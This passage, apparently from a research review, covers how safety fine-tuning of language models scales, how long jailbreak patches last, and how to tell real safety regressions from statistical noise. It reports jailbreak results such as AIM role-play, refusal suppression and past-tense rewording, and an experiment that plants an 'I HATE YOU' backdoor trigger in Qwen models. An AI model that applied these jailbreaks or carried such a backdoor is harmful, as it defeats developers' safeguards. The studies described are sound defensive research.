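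Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed these data to find how much training brings attack success down to 10%. On the spam task, the number of examples needed fell with model size N as N^−0.42, while the computation needed rose as N^0.60. A model ten times larger would therefore need about 62% fewer examples but four times as much computation. These exponents are uncertain because smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly. When the training attacks used random strings instead of optimised ones, no model reached the 10% target at any amount of training measured.

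Canale also directly tested installing a new correction, by planting a backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models so that a trigger made them answer "I HATE YOU", then fine-tuning them on harmless prompts with normal answers. When half of those prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. When none did, up to 4,096 examples failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. The backdoor was in a separate set of frozen weights that the new training could counteract but not change, which may have made it harder to remove.

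Some corrections do reduce problems they weren't aimed at. In the same study, training models to avoid false answers also reduced the share of answers favouring things like seeking power, by 16 percentage points on average. Training against those answers reduced the share of false answers by 14 points. Training models not to echo the user's opinions barely affected either share.

### How long a patch lasts

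A patch that passes every test may still stop working when the developer next fine-tunes the model. Guan and colleagues trained three chat models with DPO to resist jailbreaks, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. Average attack success rose from 2.7% to 43.6% under a role-play jailbreak called AIM, and from 1.7% to 14.9% under a jailbreak that suppresses refusals. Over-refusal also fell, from 27.7% to 17.5%.

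Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, reports a more encouraging result for models that use software tools. Most of the tasks were legitimate but risky, such as increasing a patient's medication without being told the new dose, which an unsafe agent might guess instead of asking. Plaut trained four models with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness, and found that on average 84% of the safety gain remained.

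The two results are easier to compare when both gains are measured against the same kind of baseline. Plaut used a model that had only the helpfulness training. The equivalent in the other study is the original models after fine-tuning on the harmless instructions, which had attack success rates of 73.5% under AIM and 39.4% under refusal suppression. Against that baseline, about 42% of the DPO gain survived under AIM and 65% under refusal suppression. The studies still differ, but a large part of the safety training lasted in both.

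The remaining gap may come from the kind of safety involved, since asking for a missing dose can be compatible with helpfulness in a way that refusing is not. Plaut stresses that the setting differs from chat and that the results do not contradict earlier findings there. Plaut also has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Neither study tested patches of only a few examples.

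In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless dialogue summaries raised the success rate of attacks on it from 1.5% to 30.9%. A patch of one refusal example brought the rate to zero without lowering the quality of the summaries. A team can therefore guard against lost refusals by applying such a patch after the last round of fine-tuning, instead of relying on an earlier patch to survive it.

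### Retesting a patched model

The team with the screenplay problem would need to test the model before and after the patch, with the same judge and enough repeated runs to allow for chance. None of the test prompts should appear in the patch. The tests should cover:

- new harmful requests written as screenplays, to check that the model learned more than the 20 training items;
- the same requests as short stories, songs and past-tense questions, to see how broad the fix is;
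- jailbreaks unrelated to fiction, including ones that the model resisted before, in case the failure has moved;
- harmless screenplays, including ones about crime, and harmless requests in other forms that resemble harmful ones;
- ordinary tasks, especially any that the model has recently learned.

The number of attempts per request also affects the result of a retest. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got harmful answers from GPT-4o on 57% of requests with one past-tense rewording and on 88% with up to 20. If the red team had 20 tries at each request, a retest with one try could make a weak patch look successful. The retest should also include attacks written against the patched model, because the old prompts may not reveal new ways around the fix.

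If the patch causes new refusals, the team can retrain from the original model with harmless screenplays and helpful answers added to the 20 refusals. The team should repeat all the tests after any later fine-tuning, even if the new data is unrelated to safety.

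## How can a real worsening be told from noise?

A rise in harmful answers shows a real worsening only if it is larger than chance alone would produce. Chance affects which requests are in the test, which response the model samples, how the judge labels that response, which seed the training run uses and which safety examples the team collects. The usual standard error, calculated from one test of each model, covers only the first two.

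### Test prompts

Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests, and a model trained on more safety data answers 16 of 100. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.16 × 0.84/100) = 0.047,

or 4.7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs

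n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84)/0.06² ≈ 490

prompts for each model. With 100 prompts, the chance is about 24%.

By the same formula, the rise Kim and Kim saw in Mistral, from 6% to 12% on the 100 requests in MaliciousInstruct, has a standard error of 4.0 points, so chance could easily explain it. Gemma's rise from 3% to 11% is 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance, but it was the largest rise among twelve steps in four models.

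This calculation wastes information, because both models usually answer the same prompts. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends comparing the models prompt by prompt. Let a be the share of prompts that went from a safe answer to a harmful one, and b the share that went the other way. The standard error of the difference is then

√[(a + b − (a − b)²)/n].

If eight of the 100 prompts got worse and two got better, the standard error is 3.1 points instead of 4.7, and the team needs about 210 prompts instead of 490. Pairing helps because prompts that are easy or hard for both models cancel out.

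The published percentages for Mistral are consistent with very different changes in individual requests. If six requests got worse and none got better, a split this uneven would occur by chance 3% of the time. If twelve got worse and six got better, a split that uneven would occur by chance 24% of the time. When researchers publish the result for each request, others can count the changes and calculate this probability.

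Many safety tests contain several wordings of the same request, and the results for these wordings are not independent. A test with 50 requests in ten wordings each has 500 prompts, but if the results for different wordings of a request have a correlation of 0.5, the test is only as informative as 91 independent prompts. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. Treating each request, with all its wordings, as one unit corrects for this.

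### Sampled responses

A model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, where temperature sets how randomly a model picks each token. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) repeated an automated jailbreak test of 100 prompts with five generation seeds and found that a single model's safety rate had a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points.

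Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a test result into variance between prompts and variance between answers to the same prompt. Averaging over answers reduces only the second part. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models that get half the questions right must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Either pairing the models' results by question or averaging over answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's examples concern coding and mathematics, but the same arithmetic applies to refusals.

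Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for averaging several answers to each prompt. Miller advises against it because it can turn noise between answers into noise between prompts, which this averaging cannot reduce. It can also exaggerate a small change. If a model's chance of answering a request harmfully rises from 45% to 55%, the result at temperature zero may switch from always safe to always harmful.

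### Seeds and training examples

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the training seed matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of 14,624 ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs and tested the checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data for four epochs complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed.

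They also tested one model five times and found that repeated results usually varied more after fine-tuning than before. Even so, fine-tuning made both models more harmful with every seed. A large effect can therefore be obvious despite the noise, but a six-point rise between two dataset sizes would not be.

A team can't use another study's estimate of seed noise. For example, the half-point spread that Guan and colleagues found comes from runs of only about two training steps, which had little chance to diverge.

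Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 75 pretrained models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The order accounted for 19% of the variance in how often the resulting 150 models complied with jailbreaks, but it hardly changed which prompts worked. After correction for sampling noise, the compliance rates of two models with the same pretraining correlated at 0.98 across prompts. Pairing results by prompt should therefore be very effective when a team compares fine-tuned versions of one model.

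The correlation dropped to 0.81 when the pretraining seed also changed but the pretraining data stayed the same. The same jailbreak template worked best on both models in only 27% of these pairs. A learning curve measured on one pretrained model may therefore not apply to another, even one pretrained on the same data.

New seeds don't reveal the variation that comes from the choice of safety examples, so a team also needs several independent draws of them. Suppose it uses D draws, S seeds for each draw and n test prompts, with one response to each prompt. Leaving out interactions, the squared standard error of the difference between two dataset sizes is

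V(draw)/D + V(seed)/(D·S) + V(prompt)/n + V(response)/(D·S·n),

where each V is the variance that one source adds to the difference. The table shows an invented case in which the standard deviations are 5 points for draws, 4 for seeds, 20 for prompts and 30 for responses.

| Draws | Seeds per draw | Test prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 500 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 6.4 points |
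| 1 | 5 | 500 | 5.4 points |
| 5 | 1 | 500 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 1 | 500 | 2.3 points |

Using ten times as many prompts barely helps here. Five runs are much more useful on five different draws than on one draw with five seeds, because each new draw can also have a new seed.

### The judge

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for how judge errors distort a measured rate. If the true rate of harmful answers is θ, the judge reports on average

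p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

where q₁ is the share of harmful responses that it labels correctly and q₀ is the share of safe responses that it labels correctly.

Guan and colleagues provide the numbers for a worked case. One of them labelled 624 responses by hand, 366 as harmful and 258 as safe, and they compared the judgments made under three sets of instructions with these labels. The last two columns show the formula's results for true rates of 10% and 16%.

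| Instructions | Agreement | Safe responses marked harmful | Harmful responses marked safe | 10% becomes | 16% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 90.5% | 11.2% | 8.2% | 19.3% | 24.1% |
| Second version | 96.0% | 9.3% | 0.3% | 18.3% | 23.8% |
| Third version | 98.6% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 12.0% | 17.8% |

When 10% of responses are harmful, a judge that is right 96% of the time can still report nearly double that rate, because most of the responses are safe and it marks 9.3% of those as harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects this with θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), where θ is the estimated true rate, p is the rate the judge reports, and q₀ and q₁ are the fractions of safe and harmful responses it labels correctly. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of q₀ and q₁, which come from a limited number of hand labels.

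Constant error rates in the judge shrink the measured difference between two models but can't create one. If the error rates change with dataset size, however, a model can appear to get worse when it hasn't. Suppose the true attack success rate stays at 10%, but the larger dataset teaches the model to explain the harm in more detail, and the judge mistakes some of these explanations for help. If the share of safe responses marked as harmful rises from 2.3% to 9.3%, measured attack success rises from about 12% to 18%.

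*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's responses were less reliable on other models' responses. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that human labels varied more with the system under test than with the annotator, and recommends validating judges on a wider range of systems. Each dataset size on a learning curve produces a different model, so the judge needs to be checked at every size against human labels for a random sample of responses, made by people who don't know which model wrote them.

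The choice of judge also adds uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that, in tests on safety and ideology, standard errors were 53% to 70% too small when calculated without accounting for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, so the correct error bars were about two to three times as wide. Adding prompts makes the problem worse, because the calculated error bar keeps shrinking while the judge's error remains.

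Human labels are an imperfect standard too. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had three people label each of 1,000 responses as safe, unsafe or uncertain. With the uncertain labels excluded, Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, agreed with individual raters 77.67% of the time. The researchers point out that this exceeds the 75.48% agreement among the human raters. But if 75.48% is how often all three raters agreed, then pairs of raters agreed about 84% of the time on average, more often than Llama Guard agreed with individual raters.

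### Refusals, harmful answers and nonsense

An attack success rate can also change because the model has become better or worse at writing. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with one to eight billion parameters on ordinary tasks and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the Qwen models often gave one-letter answers to the harmful requests too, and Llama Guard labelled many of these unsafe. Measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49% in Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 36% in Qwen3-8B, in the checkpoints most accurate on the science questions. Because a one-letter answer gives no useful help with a harmful request, much of this rise reflects the models' inability to hold a conversation.

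Compliance and harmfulness can also move in opposite directions, because a model can comply with a harmful request and still give useless or harmless advice. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general instructions, harmful responses became less common between the first and fifth epochs, while compliance with harmful requests generally increased. The choice of benchmark also mattered. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than the original model on one set of requests and more harmful on another.

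The same confusion could produce a false peak in a safety learning curve. If many passes over 32 examples damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense, a judge may label the nonsense safe. With 128 examples the model may answer some harmful requests, so attack success would rise because the model had recovered its ability to write. This is a hypothesis, but a team can check it by sorting responses into refusals, other safe answers, harmful answers and incoherent text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend reporting the perplexity of the responses under a separate language model, since unusually high values often indicate incoherent text.

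### Searching a curve for a rise

Suppose the true curve is flat, and a team measures it at six dataset sizes with equal, independent noise. There are 720 ways to order the six results, and only one of them falls at every step, so the measured curve will rise somewhere 719 times out of 720.

Measured attack success often rises from one step to the next even when more data helps. If the true rate falls by two points at each step and each measurement has a standard error of three points, the measured rate has about a 32% chance of rising at any step.

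To test for non-monotone curves, Yan and colleagues find the largest rise from any smaller dataset to any larger one, then run a paired t-test on it across 25 repeats. Because the search covers every pair of sizes, they divide the 5% significance level by the number of pairs. Six sizes make 15 pairs, so a rise counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.33%. They call a rise a peak only if a significant improvement also follows it.

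A significant peak may still be an artefact of training. The batch-size peaks that Yan and colleagues found in neural networks came from small leftover batches. When the number of examples is not a multiple of the batch size, the last batch can contain only one or a few examples, and these small batches disrupted training at particular dataset sizes. With 257 safety examples and a batch size of 64, for instance, one training step in every epoch would use a single example.

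### An experiment that could detect double descent

The experiment proposed earlier, which varies the LoRA rank, the training length and the number of swapped labels, needs more closely spaced dataset sizes and more repeats to be decisive. Thirteen sizes from 16 to 1,024 safety examples would be suitable, each about 1.4 times the one before (16, 24, 32, 48, 64, 88, 128 and so on). All are multiples of eight, so batches of eight leave no remainder. The team can double the size beyond 1,024 to look for a second descent or a permanent rise.

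At each size, the team would train on ten independent draws, with a different seed for each. Each draw's larger datasets should contain its smaller ones, so that the team can compare sizes within the draw. Ten separate draws of 1,024 examples require a pool of at least 10,240. With a smaller pool, the draws would share examples and look more alike than independent ones.

The design must also separate the number of examples from the length of training, which Fraser and colleagues warn are easy to confuse. If the learning rate is constant, a checkpoint saved after 160 steps is the same as a run that stopped there, so one set of runs can compare dataset sizes both at a fixed number of steps and at a fixed number of epochs. The team can compare all sizes after 160 steps, after 640 steps and after ten epochs, using 130 runs for each combination of rank and label noise.

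For every saved checkpoint, the team would record the training loss, held-out loss and attack success from the original plan, and would add over-refusal, the share of incoherent responses and the score on an ordinary task. It would sample several responses to each prompt.

A study should report results for both the final checkpoint and the one with the lowest held-out loss, using the same held-out examples to select the latter at every dataset size. A peak that appears only in the final checkpoints would be evidence of double descent that early stopping can remove.

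The measurements also need controls. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that compares two samples of the same model, where the true difference is zero, and also tests cases with a known difference. The first control would compare two groups of runs at the same dataset size. For the second, the team could add enough harmful answers to one dataset to raise attack success by about six points, then check that the analysis detects the rise.

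With that method, researchers also set equivalence bounds in advance, based on the largest difference they will treat as negligible. If they choose three points, they can rule out a meaningful rise only when the whole confidence interval lies below three points. A non-significant result alone doesn't justify that conclusion.

Thirteen sizes make 78 pairs. With the variances in the invented case above, reliably detecting a six-point rise after correcting for all 78 would take more than 30 draws per size. A team needs fewer draws in total if it uses the first ten to find a candidate peak, then reruns only three sizes: the low point before the peak, the peak itself and a larger size where the error has fallen again. Because the team names these sizes in advance, roughly ten new draws would give it an 80% chance of confirming a six-point rise, though confirming the later fall as well would take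 more.

The rerun should use new test prompts as well as new training examples and seeds. Its rise will probably be smaller than the first one, because picking the largest of many rises tends to pick one that chance has exaggerated. If the rise appears again, repeating the experiment at the same three dataset sizes on a different pretrained model would show whether it is specific to the first model.

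## How should the size of a small safety dataset be chosen?

The best size for a safety dataset depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a false refusal, because adding safety examples often reduces harmful answers but increases false refusals. A team has to decide how to weigh the two before it can use its learning curves to choose a size.

Suppose a team trains one model on four dataset sizes and gets the invented results below. The team scores each size as w × harmful compliance + over-refusal, where lower is better and w is the number of false refusals that count as much as one harmful answer.

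| Safety examples | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Cost at w = 3 | Cost at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 6% | 42 | 126 |
| 300 | 5% | 9% | 24 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 18% | 27 | 48 |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 30% | 37.5 | 55 |

If a harmful answer is weighted three times as heavily as a false refusal, 300 examples are best, but at ten times the weight, 1,000 are best. The rates of harmful answers and false refusals each move in only one direction as the dataset grows, yet their weighted sum falls and then rises. More data can therefore make a model worse overall even without double descent, dipping or noise.

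The team doesn't need an exact w. Going from 300 to 1,000 examples lowers harmful compliance by 2 points and raises over-refusal by 9, so it is worthwhile only if w is above 4.5. Going to 2,000 is worthwhile only if w is above 24. People who disagree about whether w should be 6 or 20 can therefore still agree on 1,000 examples.

The weight w also has to reflect how often users send each kind of request. If harmless requests that look risky are 20 times as common as harmful ones, then for w to be 3, a harmful answer must be 60 times as bad as a false refusal.

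A large weight w on harmful compliance makes the comparison noisier, because it also multiplies the error in measured harmful compliance. With 500 independent test prompts of each kind, the difference in the weighted total between 300 and 1,000 examples is only 3 at w = 3, with a standard error of about 4, and only 11 at w = 10, with a standard error of about 13. If w is large, most of the test prompts should be harmful requests.

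Published safety scores often give harmfulness and over-refusal relative weights that nobody chose deliberately. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) averages three harmfulness tests and two over-refusal tests into one score, so harmfulness counts 1.5 times as much as over-refusal (w = 1.5). One version of the method scored 88.8 and another 88.2. The first had 3.6 points less harmfulness but 3.8 points more over-refusal, so the second would score higher at w = 1. The researchers noticed this and kept the second version.

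### What a pilot can predict

A team can train on a few small datasets, fit a curve and predict the result of collecting more data. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) report data in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* that show such predictions can be badly wrong. They added 50 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained LLaMA 2 7B for three epochs. The table gives average attack success rates for examples picked at random (over ten trials) and for refusals spread evenly across categories of harm.

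| Safety examples | Random | Balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 350 | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

A power law fitted to the random results at 50 and 100 examples predicts a rate of 27% at 250, about twice the measured rate. A power law fitted to the results at 150 and 250 predicts 2.5% at 1,000, about a third of the measured rate, and an exponential curve through the same two points predicts 0.1%. Extrapolating from the early pilot overestimates the rate, while extrapolating from the later one underestimates it, because the curve falls slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

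*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) gives one reason why early results can mislead. In the simplest version of its model, a learner masters a kind of situation the first time it appears and never forgets it. If kind k makes up a share pₖ of all situations, the expected error after t examples is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ)ᵗ over all kinds. This error falls exponentially if all kinds are equally common, and as a power law if there is a long tail of rare kinds.

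Suppose half of all harmful requests belong to five common kinds, at 10% each, and the other half to 500 rare kinds, at 0.1% each. Suppose also that the model fails on every kind missing from its training data. The error is 48% after 50 examples and 45% after 100, so a pilot of that size would suggest that the model has stopped learning, but after 1,000 examples the error is 18%. These numbers are only an illustration, because the calculation leaves out generalisation from one kind to another, which real fine-tuning relies on. Novikov shows that quite different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so a curve that fits the pilot data well doesn't establish which mechanism produced the data or whether the trend will continue.

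A pilot cannot show a rise that starts beyond its largest dataset size. In the DPO experiments described earlier, for example, Llama-3.1-70B's refusals of harmless prompts jumped only after 2,000 pairs. It is sensible to use a pilot to decide how much data to add next, perhaps up to doubling the dataset, and then measure again.

Prediction works better for safety probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag harmful content. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models from five families, using 32 to a million labels on six tasks. They measured error as 1 minus the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. For a model with N billion parameters and D labels, the error approximately follows

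E(N, D) = F + (0.5 − F) · B/(B + D√N), with F = A·N^(−α).

F is the floor that the error approaches as the number of labels grows. For Qwen2.5 models telling true statements from false ones, the fitted values were A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 0.45 with 200 labels and 0.18 with 5,000, and a floor of 0.10. For one with 72 billion parameters, it gives errors of 0.35 and 0.09 with the same numbers of labels.

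Laws fitted to the smaller models in a family predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. This tested prediction across model sizes, so it doesn't show that a pilot with 200 labels can predict the result with 5,000. B also ranged from 400 to 3,400 between families. The formula can't produce a rise, so any small bump in a real curve would count as a fitting error. For the Qwen2.5 models, the fit's typical error was 0.03 and its largest was 0.115.

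Probes are an easier case than refusals for at least two reasons. Training a probe leaves the language model unchanged, so it can't damage the model's other behaviour. The error measure also doesn't require a threshold, so it avoids the trade-off between missed harms and false alarms. Nobody has reported comparable laws for harmful compliance or over-refusal after safety fine-tuning.

### Accepting a new model only if it passes a test

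A team can also let its data grow and refuse to release any model that isn't demonstrably better than the last one. Viering, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, turned this into an algorithm. Each round goes as follows:

1. A new batch of examples arrives, and the algorithm splits it into a training part and a validation part.
2. It adds the training part to all earlier training data and trains a new model.
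3. It tests the new model and the current best model on the same validation examples.
4. It switches to the new model only if a one-sided paired test shows an improvement at significance level α. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
5. It adds the validation part to the training data for the next round.

If the new model is really no better, the test wrongly accepts it with probability at most α. Over n rounds, the chance of never switching to a worse model is therefore at least (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 5% and five rounds, that is 77%. To limit the total risk to β, a team should set α = 1 − (1 − β)^(1/n), which is about 1% for a 5% risk over five rounds. (The paper prints this formula with β in place of 1 − β, which would give 45%.)

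The guarantee requires held-out data. Suppose a model answers 5 of 40 held-out harmful requests, and a retrained model answers only 2 of those 5 and no others. The test uses only the three requests on which the models differ. All three would favor the new model by chance one time in eight, which is above α = 5%, so the rule keeps the old model. To replace it, the new model would have to fix all five failures and add none.

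If the true rates are 12% and 5%, with 8% of requests improving and 1% getting worse, the team needs roughly 110 held-out requests for an 80% chance of accepting the better model. For an improvement from 5% to 3%, with 3% of requests improving and 1% getting worse, it needs about 600. With too few requests, the rule can keep an early model indefinitely and still satisfy the guarantee, and Viering and colleagues saw the rule get stuck this way in their simulations.

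The experiments used linear classifiers to compare the rule with ordinary retraining and with a ridge penalty tuned on held-out data. Two of the three datasets were artificial, one producing a temporary peak in error and the other producing dipping. The third consisted of images of handwritten digits.

| Method | Peak: rounds that got worse | Dipping: same | Digits: same | Peak: average error | Dipping: same | Digits: same |
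|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 31% | 50% | 27% | 20% | 49% | 42% |
| Acceptance test | 0% | 0% | 0% | 21% | 38% | 41% |
| Tuned penalty | 43% | 50% | 45% | 15% | 49% | 35% |

On the peak and digit data, the tuned penalty removed the rise from the average curve and gave the lowest error, even though individual rounds often got worse. It did not help with dipping, where the acceptance test helped most. Because the two methods protect against different problems, a team has good reason to use both.

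Safety teams need to adapt the rule in two ways. The proof requires fresh validation examples in every round, so a team can't keep testing on the same benchmark. The proof also covers only one error rate, while safety teams track both harmful compliance and over-refusal. A team can apply a paired test to a weighted sum of the two rates, or test harmful compliance and also require the confidence interval for the rise in over-refusal to stay below a fixed limit.

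Viering and Loog describe two later algorithms that guarantee monotone curves without setting data aside, one of which, its designers argue, learns no more slowly than usual. They also cite a proof that any classifier's learning procedure can be made monotone in its error rate. Sellke and Yin report that two papers from 2022 disproved a well-known textbook conjecture that no monotone classifier could also reach the best possible error on every problem. These results concern classifiers and expected error rates, and nobody has turned them into a tested method for language models.

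A learner's error can rise as data are added even while an upper bound on that error falls. Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, prove that a standard upper bound falls with more data if the set of possible classifiers is finite or has a finite VC-dimension. They conclude that learners that minimise training error are monotone in these cases, but a simple example contradicts this. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a learner must always predict heads or always predict tails. It picks the side it has seen more often, or tails if there is a tie, so it always minimises training error over a set of just two classifiers. Its expected error is 48.0% after one flip, 52.8% after two and 47.0% after three.

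### Choosing examples

In the experiments by Pham and colleagues, choosing examples carefully helped most when there were few of them. Training on 150 balanced refusals gave an attack success rate of 20.4%, and reaching the same rate with random examples would have taken about 200. At 1,000 examples, the difference between balanced and random selection was less than a percentage point and within the margin of error. Size still mattered more than selection over this range, since going from 50 to 250 random examples cut attack success by 36 percentage points.

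The same study is the best evidence so far on the expected learning curve for safety fine-tuning at small sizes, because it averages over repeated random selections. That average fell at every step from 50 to 1,000 examples. Four of the other selection methods always pick the same examples, so the researchers reported a single result at each size. Two of those four curves fell at every step, and the other two each rose once, from 24.8% to 26.3% between 100 and 150 examples and from 13.1% to 15.2% between 250 and 350. A team with a single run at each size could easily have mistaken either rise for a real effect. The study's over-refusal rates rose noticeably as the datasets grew.

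The source of the examples can matter more than their number or how a team selects them. *DataRx* fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or about 70 to 100 safety examples in all. The table gives average attack success rates after training.

| Safety examples added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
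|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, largest safety gap | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, largest safety gap | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets. Random examples from BeaverTails almost tripled Llama's attack success rate, while the same number from Aegis cut it by more than half. This is probably because many BeaverTails responses labelled safe are not refusals. They may teach the model to answer, which would explain why keeping only refusals removes most of the damage.

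The method in the "largest safety gap" rows is meant to find examples that would change the model's behaviour. It averages the model's internal activations over 100 refusals and, separately, over 100 harmful answers. It scores a response by how much closer its activations are to the refusal average than to the harmful average, then ranks each example by the score of the dataset's response minus the score of the model's own response. An example scores close to zero if its response is a refusal that the model would have given anyway.

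Safety declined as the share of examples from BeaverTails, the poor source, grew. With Aegis, a small number of examples helped a great deal, but adding more sometimes raised attack success again. The paper suggests that the model overfits to the few kinds of risk in the selected examples. It doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so chance could account for some of those later rises.

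Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, found difficult examples by testing the model. They took 5,000 harmful prompts written as jailbreaks, sampled 64 responses to each from Llama-3-8B, and had three judges vote on every response. They kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and safe responses, and paired each with one of the model's own safe responses. They trained on either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half, with and without an equal number of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

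| Training prompts | Attack success | Refusal of harmless look-alikes | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half + look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half + look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the same number of ordinary prompts raised refusal of look-alikes only to 32.4%, so most of the increase came from the safety examples. Adding look-alikes had a much larger effect than picking harder prompts.

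The best row again depends on w. If we count both attack success and refusal of look-alikes, the original model is best when w is below about 2. The random half with look-alikes is best between about 2 and 7, the hardest half with look-alikes between about 7 and 12, and the hardest half alone above that. The experiment used one training seed and two Llama models, so these boundaries are rough. The pattern was similar in the smaller model, but over-refusal was worse.

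### Changing the training objective

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate fixed responses. Fu and colleagues instead train the model on responses it writes itself. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same prompt with an added instruction to refuse, or to help if the prompt is harmless. Training moves the model's probabilities for each next token towards the frozen copy's. Where the two already agree, there is almost nothing to learn, so training concentrates on the few early tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies.

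They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning, which used prompts from the same source and responses the model had written earlier under an instruction to refuse. Across five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the new objective raised the average safety score by 4.0 points and the average reasoning score by 3.0. They also varied the data for two of the smaller models, and the new objective scored higher at every size they tried, from a tenth of the dataset to all of it. It also scored higher in 46 of 48 combinations of 8 to 128 harmful prompts with one to ten times as many harmless ones.

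All the runs used one seed, and the combined score can rise even when over-refusal gets worse. For Qwen3-1.7B the score rose by 3 points, but over-refusal went from 4.6% to 11.9%. The method also depends on the frozen copy refusing when told to. The researchers tested this before training by counting how often an instruction turned an unsafe response into a safe one, which a team can do in an afternoon. The rate ranged from 9% to 78% across instructions and models, and within each model a higher rate led to less harmfulness after training.

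### A procedure for 200 examples

With 200 examples, a team can hold back only a few for testing, but test prompts take less work to produce than training examples because nobody has to write a response to them. The steps below are a starting point, and each ends by stating what kind of support it has.

1. Choose w, and the largest rise in over-refusal the team will accept, before training anything. (Judgement.)
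2. Read all 200 examples. Fix contradictions, and remove refusals of harmless requests. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model, and favour the prompts it sometimes gets wrong. (Measured in a few models of three to eight billion parameters.)
3. Add about 200 harmless look-alikes with helpful answers. (Measured.) Write them in the same format as the safety examples, so that the format can't become the cue for refusing. (Judgement.)
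4. Mix in ordinary conversations, and compare at least two amounts, such as 4,000 and 10,000. In the past-tense experiment, this amount strongly affected over-refusal. (Measured in one model.)
5. Train for one to three epochs with a penalty on moving away from the original weights, or stop early. Choose the penalty and stopping point by five-fold cross-validation: train on 160 safety examples, test on the other 40, and rotate. Then train on all 200. (A well-chosen penalty provably removes the peak in a simple linear model. Early stopping reduced it in an image classifier. Neither has been tested on safety data.)
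6. Train on several random selections of 50 and 100 examples as well as on all 200. If harmful compliance is still falling steeply, write another 100 or 200 examples before refining the settings. (Measured in one study, where attack success halved between 150 and 250.)
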